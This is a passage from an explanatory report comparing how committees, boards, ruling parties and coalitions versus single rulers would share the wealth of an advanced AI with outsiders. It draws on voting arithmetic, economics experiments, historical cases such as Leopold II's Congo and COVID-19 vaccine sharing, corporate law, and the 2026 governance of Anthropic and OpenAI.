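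| Paying to reduce a stranger's earnings | Bauer and colleagues | 4% of individuals did so, against 2% of groups that talked and 13% of people whose choices the group hid |

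## How do members' wishes become the group's decision?

In Brady and Wu's gift-exchange experiment, whether groups were kinder than individuals depended on the procedure the groups followed. Arithmetic shows why procedure can matter so much, even if joining a group changes nobody's mind.

### A committee of nine

Suppose that either one of nine people or a committee of all nine will control an advanced AI. Each person has a 0.3 probability of being generous, meaning that they would share the AI's wealth with outsiders if they alone decided. Otherwise they would keep it. Each person's generosity is independent of the others', so learning that one is generous doesn't change the probability that another is.

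One ruler shares with probability 0.30. A committee of nine that votes by simple majority shares only if at least five members are generous. If each member is generous with probability 0.30, independently of the others, the chance that exactly k of them are is C(9, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(9 − k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. For k = 5 this is 126 × 0.00243 × 0.2401, or about 0.07. Adding the chances for six through nine brings the total to about 0.10, so the committee shares about a third as often as the ruler.

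A nine-member committee that must be unanimous to share will do so only if every member is generous, which happens about once in 50,000 cases (0.3^9). The founders could instead make sharing the default and require all nine to agree before the committee keeps the money. Any one member could then veto keeping it, so the committee would share unless all nine were selfish. The probability of sharing would be 1 − 0.7^9, or about 0.96.

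The members could also split control, with each free to give away a ninth of the wealth without asking the others. The chance that outsiders get something is again 0.96, but they usually get only part of the total. On average they receive 30% of it, the same as from one ruler. But one ruler gives everything or nothing, while more than half the time the nine members together give two or three ninths.

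| Rule | Chance of sharing if each person is generous with probability 0.3 | The same with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler decides | 30% | 60% |
| Five of nine must agree to share | 10% | 73% |
| Six of nine must agree to share | 3% | 48% |
| All nine must agree to share | 0.002% | 1% |
| All nine must agree to keep | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Each controls a ninth (chance that outsiders get something) | 96% | over 99.9% |

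A majority vote amplifies whichever way most members lean. A majority committee shares less often than one ruler if generous people are a minority among those who might gain power, and more often if they are a majority. Stricter rules such as unanimity favour whatever happens when the members can't agree.

Which column is more accurate depends on what counts as generous. About two-thirds of the Innsbruck students gave something when they decided alone, and a committee of nine such people would vote for some gift about 84% of the time. A proposal to give away half would almost always fail, because few of the students gave that much.

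### Members who resemble each other

Real committee members are seldom independent. A ruling party promotes people who share its leaders' outlook, and a founder may choose a whole board. Suppose that with probability 0.5 all nine members have the same disposition, with a 30% chance that it is generous, and that otherwise they are independent as before. The majority committee then shares 20% of the time, up from 10%. The unanimous committee shares 15% of the time instead of almost never, and the committee in which any member can veto keeping shares 63% of the time, down from 96%. If the members always have the same disposition, the committee shares 30% of the time under every rule, just as one person would.

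Not knowing how generous the candidates are has a similar effect. If the true probability that a candidate favors sharing is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, one ruler shares 45% of the time and a majority committee about 42%. An observer this unsure has little reason to prefer either. Requiring unanimity still leads to much less sharing, because all nine members rarely agree to share even when the probability is 0.6.

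### Choosing how much to give

A committee also has to decide how much to share. Suppose the AI yields 100 units of wealth a year and its nine members want to give away 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 units.

| Rule | Units given to outsiders |
|---|---|
| One member, picked at random, rules | 20 on average |
| Majority vote | 5 |
| All must agree, and the committee keeps everything until they do | 0 |
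| Each member gives from their own ninth | 20 |

Under majority vote, the group gives 5, the amount the median member wants. As many members want to give less than this as want to give more. Any larger gift loses to 5 because five members want to give 5 or less, and any smaller gift loses because five want to give 5 or more.

The committee gives a quarter of what a random ruler would give on average, though no member has become more selfish. The average is high because two members are very generous, but a majority can outvote them. The Innsbruck teams' gifts were likewise closer to the median student's gift than to the average. A random ruler is also a gamble for outsiders, since two of the nine members would give them nothing and only four would give more than 5 units.

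### Who moves the group's choice?

Real groups talk and bargain, so the median member may not get their way. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015), in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, tested which members have the most influence. They put 130 students into groups of five to play the second player in a gift-exchange game. The first player, always an individual, could send the group up to 10 tokens, which the experimenters tripled. The group then chose how many tokens to send back, and the experimenters tripled those too.

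Before any discussion, each member secretly wrote down the choice they would make for the group. Half the time, one of these answers, picked at random, replaced the group's decision, so the answers mattered. The members then talked face to face in a private room and agreed on a choice in whatever way they liked.

On average, groups sent back 4.3 tokens fewer than the first player had sent them. The members' private answers averaged 3.9 fewer, and the median member's answer averaged 4.2 fewer. Groups were therefore significantly less generous than their average member (p = 0.035) but not significantly different from their median member.

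Ambrus and colleagues also estimated how much the group's gift rose for each extra token that a particular member had privately wanted to send:

| Member of the group | Effect on the group's gift of each extra token |
|---|---|
| Least generous | 0.03 |
| Second least generous | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.27 |
| Second most generous | 0.30 |
| Most generous | 0.06 |

The middle three members had nearly all the influence on the group's decision, so the median member did not decide alone. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the three. The two members at the extremes had no significant effect.

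A member's influence depended mostly on how their preference compared with those of the rest of the group. Each student served in three different groups, and their relative position in a group was a better predictor of how far its choice would be from their own than who they were. Someone whose view is ignored as extreme on one committee could therefore be influential on another.

The five numbers add up to almost exactly 1, and the groups showed no general shift towards selfishness beyond what their members' answers implied. They gave less than the average member because a few generous people raised the average. This challenges the idea that discussion makes groups selfish, but it is weaker evidence about loyalty. Members' private answers were already choices for the group, so any loyalty would have affected them too. In one session, 15 students also chose for themselves alone and sent back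 0.15 tokens more than they did for the group, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Bargaining and vetoes

Ambrus and colleagues use a bargaining model to explain why members near the median have more influence. In each round, a random member proposes a gift, and it passes if three of the five accept it. Otherwise they try again, and everyone loses something from the delay. If members are very impatient, they accept almost anything, so everyone's proposal has an equal chance and the average outcome is the mean of their wishes. If they are very patient, they reject anything far from the median, so the group ends up there. At intermediate levels of patience, members near the median can propose what they want, while those at the extremes have to move their proposals toward the median to get them accepted.

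Outcomes are harder to predict when decisions must be unanimous. In the same model, very patient members usually settle between their median and mean preferences. In a rival model, where proposals come from outside the group, the two most extreme members determine what can pass because they are the hardest to satisfy.

Both models assume that delay hurts everyone. That may be true of a coalition that can't use its AI until its members agree. But if the coalition can use the wealth while it argues about outsiders' share, the least generous member loses nothing by refusing forever. Under a veto, what members lose by disagreeing therefore matters as much as what they want.

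The experiment also found that when the same group made another decision, members' private answers moved towards the group's previous choice, and the most extreme answers moved most. Members of a lasting committee may grow more alike in this way, which would make the assumption of independence less realistic over time.

### Sharing the blame

So far, we have assumed that people want the same thing alone and on a committee. But sharing a decision may also make them feel less responsible for its result. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* with a dictator game. The dictator could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or give them both $5. Most dictators who decided alone chose the equal split. In another version, two dictators decided, and the selfish outcome happened only if both chose it. Either could protect the recipient by giving up $1, yet a larger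 share chose selfishly than when dictators decided alone.

Dictators who chose selfishly in the two-dictator game probably did so because each could tell themselves that the other could prevent the bad outcome and would share the blame for it. They weren't hiding their choices, since a recipient who got $1 would know that both dictators had been selfish.

*Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2016) tested the same rule in a trust game. The first player could take a safe payoff of 2 each or trust the second player, who then chose between 5 each and a selfish split of 6 and 1. Only 1 of 16 second players who decided alone chose the selfish split. When there were two second players and the selfish split required both to choose it, 9 of 20 did. Both members of a random pair would choose it about 0.4% of the time at the first rate and 20% at the second. When the participants played again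 with changed roles, the gap was smaller (3 of 16 against 9 of 20). These samples are small.

Regner also tested a version with a single second player, in which a computer ignored the player's choice half the time and picked one of the two splits at random. Six of the 16 second players were selfish. So people can become more selfish without a partner, though the computer also let them hide their choice from the first player.

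This effect weakens the case for letting any one member veto a decision not to share, but it would have to be very large to overturn that case. Under this rule, a committee of nine independent members still shares more often than a single ruler who is generous 30% of the time, as long as each member's chance of being generous is above about 4%.

### When one selfish member is enough

Outsiders fare much worse under the opposite rule, where one member is enough to cause the harm. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered students €10 if they agreed to the killing of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of 124 students who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 students decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without talking. Anyone who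 took the money got €10 whatever the others did, but if at least one member took it, all eight mice died. In these groups 58.6% of students took the money, and no group saved its mice.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. When students decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of donating €15. In groups of eight, which could donate €120 only if every member gave up their €10, 58.3% of students kept the money, and none of the 15 groups donated.

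The rule caused most of the harm here. Even if students in groups had been as generous as those who decided alone, all eight members would have refused the money in under 1% of the mouse groups and about 2% of the charity groups.

The change in behaviour makes sense if people care about consequences. In the charity groups, a student was pivotal, meaning their own choice decided the outcome, only if all seven others donated. Since 41.7% of students donated, the chance of this was about 0.2%. Giving up €10 therefore added only about 26 cents to the expected donation (0.0022 × €120), compared with €15 for someone who decided alone.

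Students in the groups greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal, but those who thought it was lower were more likely to be selfish. When the charity groups unexpectedly played again, after hearing whether anyone had blocked the donation, the share of selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among students who decided alone. About 18% of those who were certain that their choice couldn't matter still refused the money, which Falk and colleagues take as a sign that they followed a moral rule regardless of the result.

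In another version, students chose one after another and could see what earlier members had done. Almost everyone took the money once somebody else had, and only two of 30 groups donated. The first time they played, students who chose first in their group were about as generous as students who decided alone, and 43% of them took the money. When they played again, 77% took it.

These experiments resemble an arrangement in which each member controls part of the wealth, but a joint gift to outsiders fails unless everyone contributes. A formal vote gives members different incentives. When nine people decide by majority, one member's vote changes the result only if the other eight split evenly, which happens 14% of the time if each is generous with probability 0.3. If sharing would cost a member €1,000, voting for it therefore costs them about €140 on average. But the vote also does only 14% as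 much good on average as deciding alone would, so someone who cares only about consequences should vote as they would decide alone.

Someone who also likes to feel generous might vote for sharing more readily than they would give alone, because the good feeling costs them less. The two-dictator game is a fair test of this idea, since a dictator's generous choice costs money and helps the recipient only if the other dictator is selfish. The dictators became less generous, which suggests that sharing the blame mattered more to them. The game was very small and its dictators didn't discuss their choices, so a board that debates openly and records its votes might behave differently.

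### Choosing an agent to be selfish

People can also avoid responsibility by leaving the decision to someone else. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly played a sharing game, either deciding for themselves how much money to give a recipient or hiring agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

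Hamman and colleagues argue that people sometimes delegate to avoid direct responsibility for a selfish act. The principal never has to choose a stingy amount, and the agent can say they are only doing what the principal hired them to do. A board could do the same by appointing a chief executive with a reputation for protecting the company's money and then never voting on outsiders' share.

Choosing an agent can change the outcome even more than voting does. Suppose a principal picks from three candidates, each generous with probability 0.3, and can tell which ones are generous. A principal who wants to keep the money gets a generous agent only if all three are generous, which happens 2.7% of the time. A principal who wants to share finds a generous agent 66% of the time.

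The second case has occurred in an experiment. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon let groups elect a leader to decide how much everyone would pay towards something that benefited them all. Groups elected leaders who made everyone contribute fully, and voted out leaders who didn't. Delegation thus stopped members from benefiting without paying.

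But these leaders were generous with the voters' money for the voters' own benefit. In some groups, a bare majority even used its control to exploit the other members' contributions. Outsiders can't vote for a leader or replace one, so their position is closer to that of the recipients in the 2010 experiments. An agent who also has to justify every gift to the members would have another reason to give outsiders little. In Pinter and colleagues' experiments, accountable leaders competed more.

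## Do real boards, ruling parties and coalitions behave like laboratory groups?

Members of a real board or ruling party work under laws and traditions that three students in a laboratory don't have, and their careers may depend on what the body decides. Nobody can randomly assign countries to be ruled by a dictator or a committee, so most evidence about real bodies comes from history, where cases differ in many ways at once. Some political scientists have instead run experiments with decisions more like the ones governments face.

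### Groups that decide on foreign policy

Some common errors of judgment, which researchers call hawkish biases, tend to make foreign policy more aggressive. One is reactive devaluation, or thinking less of a proposal because the other side made it. Another is the intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that someone who caused harm meant to. People also take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Suppose a government can either give up 50 square kilometres or fight, with an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The average loss is the same, but many people would rather fight.

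*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne, reports three large experiments on whether hawkish biases persist when people decide in groups. Some groups had a hierarchy and others were made up of equals. Groups were as biased as individuals, and neither structure significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

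In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne said that groups might be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction. Kertzer applied the finding to Vladimir Putin, who seemed willing to take more military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected. Based on the experiments, Kertzer thought group discussion would probably not make a leader in that position more careful.

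Unlike in the discontinuity effect, the groups were no worse than individuals. Both results can hold, because a group can make the same errors as its members and still be greedier or more fearful than they are. For outsiders, reactive devaluation is probably the most important of the three biases. If outsiders ask for a fixed share of the AI's proceeds, the request may seem less reasonable because it came from them. A committee would be as likely as one ruler to have this reaction.

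The participants had no armies or voters, and no careers to lose. Records of real meetings avoid that problem. The University of Michigan (2022) announced a lecture by Kertzer on 2,881 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. He and his co-authors estimated how hawkish 1,073 decision-makers were, and argued that advisers' attitudes to force affect what the state does, even though the president has the final say. Presidents choose many of their advisers, however, so hawkish advice may partly reflect a hawkish president. If the argument is right, single and collective controllers differ less in practice, because advisers influence even a ruler who decides alone.

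### Which dictatorships start conflicts?

Dictatorships offer a more direct comparison between one person and a group, because some dictators answer to nobody and others can lose their jobs if senior members of the regime turn against them. The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared them in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). She sorted regimes by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and by whether those insiders were mainly civilians or military officers:

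| | Insiders can hold the leader to account | The leader dominates the insiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian regime** | Machine, such as communist North Vietnam | Boss, such as Saddam Hussein in Iraq |
| **Military regime** | Junta, such as Argentina's generals around 1980 | Strongman, such as Idi Amin in Uganda |

Weeks then compared how often each type started militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as war. Machines started no more disputes overall than democracies, while the other three types started more than machines. Weeks argues that civilian insiders are sceptical of using force and can punish a leader who is reckless with it. Officers are more willing to fight, so a junta's leader answers to people who may approve of a war. Nobody can reliably restrain or remove a boss or a strongman.

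*The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (2004) cites earlier work that found a similar pattern, in which single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships and personalist regimes, built around one leader, were more prone to conflict. Brian Lai and Dan Slater offered a different explanation in *Institutions of the offensive* (2006). They argued that whether a regime keeps power through a party or the army matters more than whether one person or an institution makes the decisions. In their view, military regimes have a weaker hold on the population and the elite, and may start disputes to make up for it. On this account, replacing a dictator with a committee of generals would do little to reduce conflict.

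In the laboratory, leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than individuals. Weeks's result differs, probably because the audiences want different things. Members of a laboratory group earn more if their leader exploits the other side, but a party official could lose his position, and perhaps his life, in a failed war. A ruling party with an advanced AI would therefore restrain its leader from endangering the party. It might still let him keep the AI's proceeds from outsiders, since that would make party members richer.

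The type of regime may also not have caused the difference. A country with hostile neighbours may be more likely both to be ruled by generals and to fight. Violent and ambitious people may be better at seizing personal power, and Weeks herself argues that personalist regimes tend to select leaders who are readier to use force. Statistical controls can allow for differences in military strength or distance between countries, but they can't fully account for factors that researchers didn't measure. Researchers also have to judge how personal each regime was, and the leader's behaviour can easily influence that judgement.

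Regimes can also change type. After Lenin's death in 1924, a group of senior Communists ran the Soviet Union together, but within about five years Stalin dominated them. If someone hands an AI to a ruling party because parties are more cautious than strongmen, a strongman could still end up controlling it.

Most importantly, starting a war is different from refusing to share. A party that avoids conflict because it has a lot to lose could live in peace with its neighbours for decades and give them nothing. Weeks's evidence is useful for judging whether a collective controller would attack outsiders, but of very little use for judging whether it would be generous to them.

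### One king, two countries

King Leopold II was the constitutional monarch of Belgium from 1865 until his death in 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa many times the size of Belgium. Living conditions in Belgium improved under Leopold, while in the Congo he created a brutal tyranny. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls his rule of both places a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the ruler's personality and background were the same in each.

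Bueno de Mesquita's explanation comes from selectorate theory, which he developed with three colleagues. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader can reward supporters privately, with money or jobs, or pay for public goods such as schools and security, which benefit everybody.

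The number of supporters determines which is cheaper. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend, and that spending them on public goods would be worth 1 unit to every person in the country:

| Supporters the ruler needs | Worth to each supporter if the ruler hands out the money | Worth to each supporter if the ruler pays for public goods |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

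A selfish ruler should pay off his supporters if he has 50 of them but build schools if he has 10,000. In *Dateline Congo Belgium's Builder King and Top Villain*, Bueno de Mesquita makes the same point about Leopold, who did what worked best for him in Belgium and in the Congo.

Another part of the theory is more favourable to a single ruler. If a small coalition comes from a large selectorate, its members are easy to replace, so they stay loyal without receiving the whole budget. The ruler can do what he likes with the rest, and a public-spirited one could use it for good works without persuading anybody. Leaders who depend on many people have to spend almost everything on their own supporters. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as public-spirited autocrats, but he thinks such rulers are rare and that most of them have bad ideas about how to help.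 He believes Mao Zedong, for example, wanted to improve the lives of the poor, but Mao's Great Leap Forward nearly bankrupted China.

Two other predictions matter for AI. Autocrats have an incentive to imitate democrats in their first year or two, while they are still insecure, so a new controller's early generosity would be weak evidence about its later behaviour. Leaders with large incomes from natural resources are especially likely to shrink the coalition they depend on, because they don't need to tax many people. An AI that produced wealth with few workers could give its controller a similar income.

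Leopold's two countries differed in much more than their institutions. Belgium was a rich industrial country, and Leopold had acquired the Congo largely to make money from it. He was also a European ruling Africans, so racism could explain some of the difference in how he ruled. To test this, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, later ruled the same territory with a similarly small coalition, and also looted it. This is a reasonable argument that racism wasn't necessary for misrule there, although colonial rule had already damaged the country Mobutu took over.

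### The Congo before and after 1908

The 1908 handover of the Congo is closer to the question about AI, because the territory stayed the same while control passed from one man to a state with a parliament.

Leopold had won control partly with promises. He presented his Congo project as charity, though *The king's most eloquent campaigner* (Vandersmissen, 2011) calls it a "so-called 'philanthropic' project". Other governments recognised his claim in 1884 and 1885, and the agreement they signed in Berlin committed the powers in the region to free trade and to the welfare of its inhabitants. Once he had control, his officials and private companies forced villagers to collect wild rubber. Soldiers took hostages, and they killed or mutilated people in villages that didn't deliver enough. The number of deaths is unknown because nobody had counted the population beforehand. In *King Leopold's Ghost*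 (1998), the journalist Adam Hochschild estimated that the population fell by about ten million, but some historians think the evidence is too poor for any such figure.

Leopold was in much the same position as the second player in a trust game, and he returned almost nothing. Reformers in Britain, the United States and elsewhere publicised the abuses, and world opinion and the Belgian parliament forced him to give up the territory in 1908. According to Hochschild, the Belgian government took over the Free State's debts and promised Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices, to come from the Congo's own revenue.

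Conditions then improved in some ways. A minister now answered to parliament for the colony. Between 1910 and 1912 the government phased out the system under which people paid tax in rubber and let Africans gather and sell forest products themselves. The terror that had accompanied the rubber quotas largely ended.

But the Congolese still had no vote in Belgium and no share in governing the colony. The law kept the colony's budget separate from Belgium's, so Belgian taxpayers did not have to pay for its schools or hospitals. Officials continued to use forced labour for transport, mines and roads, and from 1917 they made villagers grow cotton and other crops. At independence in 1960, after more than fifty years of Belgian rule, the Congo had about 14 million people and fewer than thirty university graduates.

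Selectorate theory can explain this as well. Belgian governments depended on many people, but those people lived in Belgium. Parliament had far more reason to provide public goods for voters than for Africans, who could not vote. Moving control of an AI from one person to a large democratic body would likewise help the members of that body most. Outsiders would benefit mainly if members cared about them or found their mistreatment embarrassing.

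The change of controller caused only part of the improvement. The foreign campaign was already pressing for reform and might have forced Leopold to make changes if he had stayed. Rubber prices also collapsed after 1910, when new plantations in Asia began producing large amounts, so forced collection would have become less profitable under any controller.

Some of the damage long outlasted Leopold's rule. In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero compared places on either side of the old rubber concessions' arbitrary borders and found that those inside still have worse education, health and wealth. A controller who treats outsiders badly at the start may do harm that a better successor can't undo.

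### Sharing vaccines

Early in 2021, Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, and a few rich governments held most of them. The United States bought vaccines as a single country, while the European Union bought them as a coalition, with the European Commission negotiating contracts for 27 member states.

The US government and the European Commission both ordered far more COVID-19 vaccine than they needed. By February 2021 the US had ordered 600 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna, enough for 300 million people, when it had about 260 million adults. By January the Commission had secured up to 2.3 billion doses from several manufacturers for about 450 million people. The extra orders were partly insurance, since nobody knew which vaccines would work or when factories would deliver. In January the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that 49 richer countries had administered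 more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had administered 25 doses.

Sharing increased as supply grew:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The EU required manufacturers to get permission for exports, after AstraZeneca cut its deliveries |
| March 2021 | Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia, and the US lent about 4 million to Mexico and Canada |
| May 2021 | President Biden promised 80 million doses by the end of June, and the EU promised 100 million by the end of the year |
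| June 2021 | The US agreed to buy 500 million doses to give away, with deliveries running into 2022 |
| September 2021 | The US promised to buy another 500 million for the same purpose |

The doses the US lent in March were AstraZeneca's, which American regulators hadn't authorised, so Americans gave up almost nothing at the time by lending them. When Biden made his promise in May, about 60% of American adults had received a first dose. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one.

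A little concern for outsiders can produce this pattern. Suppose a government values a citizen's first dose at 10, a citizen's booster at 2, and a foreigner's first dose at 1, a tenth as much as a citizen's. It will give its citizens first doses and boosters before it sends anything abroad. If it valued foreigners a third as much as citizens, it would send first doses abroad before it offered boosters at home. In August 2021 the World Health Organization asked rich countries to do roughly that by delaying boosters until at least the end of September. The US announced a booster programme two weeks later, although it was also donating doses by then.

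Many donated vaccines were hard for poorer countries to use. In November 2021 the African Union's vaccine team and COVAX, the international scheme for distributing vaccines, complained that most donations arrived with little notice and a short shelf life. UNICEF said that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses that December, mainly because they were close to expiry. The problem eased in 2022, when supply was plentiful, and by late that year the US had donated more than 600 million doses.

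The coalition wasn't clearly less generous than the single country. By late March 2021, while vaccines were scarcest, factories in the EU had exported 77 million doses to 33 countries, and the US had exported hardly any. But most of the European exports were sales, and the largest buyer was the United Kingdom, so they are evidence of openness to trade more than of generosity. EU members also didn't need to agree on one donation. Each government could give away doses from its own share, much like the committee in which each member controls a ninth of the wealth, so the coalition's gifts didn't depend on its least generous member.

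Neither buyer was a single controller, since the American president answered to voters who wanted vaccines for themselves. Donating doses also protected the donors by slowing the spread of new variants. Spare doses, unlike spare money, become worthless after their expiry date. A controller with more AI wealth than its members could use might keep the surplus longer than these governments kept their vaccines.

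### When shareholders object

The law often determines how much a company's leaders may share. The best-known American case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford owned 58% of the company and dominated its board. Brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10% and had begun making their own cars.

By 1916 the company had a surplus of about $112 million. Ford announced that it would stop paying the special dividends that shareholders had come to expect and would spend the money on expansion, including a huge new plant on the River Rouge. He also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The company had sold about 470,000 cars in the previous year, so at the same level of sales the cut would save buyers about $38 million. Ford said that he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible.

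The Dodges sued, and the court held that a business corporation exists mainly for the profit of its shareholders, and that directors may not run one mainly to benefit other people. It ordered a dividend of about $19 million but let the expansion go ahead, reasoning that judges are not experts in business. The minority therefore stopped only part of Ford's plan. Ford then bought out all the other shareholders for more than $100 million, after which he and his family could run the company as they wished.

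This looks like a group holding back a generous individual, but Ford's motives are uncertain. Cheaper cars and a bigger factory could also have made the company more profitable later, and withholding dividends deprived the Dodges of money for a competing business. Ford had reason to stress his generosity in court, since he was trying to dispel the suspicion that he made too much money.

The ruling leaves boards more freedom than its language suggests. Under the business judgment rule, American courts rarely overrule directors who can give a plausible business reason for a decision. In *A. P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow* (1953), New Jersey's highest court let a company give $1,500 to Princeton University, partly because companies benefit from a healthy society. Directors lose in court mainly when they admit to putting others ahead of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two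 controlling shareholders of Craigslist had adopted a takeover defence, saying they wanted to protect the site's culture of public service from eBay, which owned about 28%. A Delaware court struck the defence down and said that directors who choose the form of a for-profit company must accept the duties to shareholders that come with it.

Members of laboratory groups feel a duty to their own side, and minority shareholders in a company can sometimes enforce such a duty in court. The duty would hardly restrict a modest gift that was good for the company's reputation. It could be a serious obstacle if a board wanted to give outsiders most of the proceeds of an advanced AI, unless the company's charter or legal form allowed it. A sole owner who wanted to do the same would have no other shareholders to sue her.

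### Do companies with a dominant owner give less?

Sole and dominant owners don't seem to use this freedom to make their companies more charitable. In *Stock Ownership and Company Contributions to Charity*, Lisa Atkinson and Joseph Galaskiewicz (1988) found that publicly held companies in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area gave less to charity if the chief executive or another individual owned a significant part of the stock.

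The simplest explanation is that managers bear the cost of a company's gifts in proportion to the shares they own. If a chief executive owns 1% of a company, a gift of $1 million costs her about $10,000, ignoring tax. If she owns 60%, it costs her $600,000. She gets much the same thanks in both cases, so a manager with few shares has a stronger incentive to give.

Ronald Masulis and Syed Walid Reza (2015) found evidence for this in *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy*. Companies whose chief executives owned more shares gave less, and so did better-governed companies. A 2003 cut in the US tax on dividends allowed a more convincing test, because it made paying out profits more attractive to executives with many shares. Companies that raised their dividends afterwards tended to reduce their giving. Masulis and Reza also found that donations often went to charities connected with the chief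 executive or directors, and they concluded that part of corporate giving serves managers at shareholders' expense.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if collective ownership made companies selfish. But in widely held companies, managers, rather than the owners as a group, decide to give away the owners' money, and the owners would often have preferred a dividend. The money may also go to a museum or university that the executives care about, which does little for the people who need money most.

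Company donations are also only a small part of what owners can give. American companies typically donate about 1% of their pre-tax profits, but a controlling owner can give from her own fortune instead. Someone who owns 60% of a company and donates half of her dividends may give far more than the company ever would, and none of that appears in its accounts. Studies of corporate giving therefore can't show whether a single owner or many owners would share more in total.

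## Who might control advanced AI collectively, and what have they promised to share?

As of December 2026, the most likely controllers of advanced AI are a handful of American companies and the Chinese Communist Party. Researchers have also proposed bodies that don't exist yet, such as a joint project of democratic states. Most of the existing bodies say they want AI to benefit everyone, but that commits them to very little, since a company could claim to do this just by selling subscriptions. Such statements matter less to outsiders than who makes the decisions, whom those people answer to, and whether anyone could hold them to a promise.

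### Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to publish how it is run when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with American regulators, describes a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors therefore have more legal room than Henry Ford had to put outsiders ahead of profit.

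Two small groups share control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder who stays on has one vote on how to use that block, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If both groups decide by simple majority, three trustees can choose most of the board, and four founders can decide most other shareholder votes.

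The founders' voting power far exceeds their ownership. Together they hold about 1.7 billion shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer price of $83. That is roughly 13% of the value of all outstanding shares, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts at $1.1 trillion. Amazon and Google each have stakes worth more than $100 billion, but according to the prospectus, strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so these two companies can profit from Anthropic without controlling it.

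The Trust has less power than its four seats suggest. Its trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to work through the directors they elect. Shortly before the listing, the forum writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the Trust had no working majority while the seat was empty.

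The trustees choose their own successors, and their governing agreement isn't public. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but otherwise the trustees seem to answer to nobody. That could be good for outsiders, since leaders in Pinter and colleagues' experiments competed more when they had to answer to their group. But the directors decide how to use the money, and they must take shareholders into account.

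The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share is gone, the company's board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This would slow down anyone who tried to take over the board, as well as shareholders who wanted a more generous one.

None of this guarantees outsiders any particular share. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei as saying on the day of the listing that powerful technology should be built "for the benefit of humankind", but he did not say how much should be shared. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if directors ignore the public purpose, but the people who are supposed to benefit cannot.

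The most specific promise is a personal one by Anthropic's founders. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That share of their Anthropic stock alone would be worth about $113 billion at the offer price, or a tenth of the company's value. The founders would choose the recipients, and outsiders couldn't force them to pay. The company itself has little to share yet. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

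### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also has a collective body above the company, but this one owns a large part of it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. The Foundation kept about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and got the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. OpenAI has raised more money since then, so the Foundation's percentage may have fallen.

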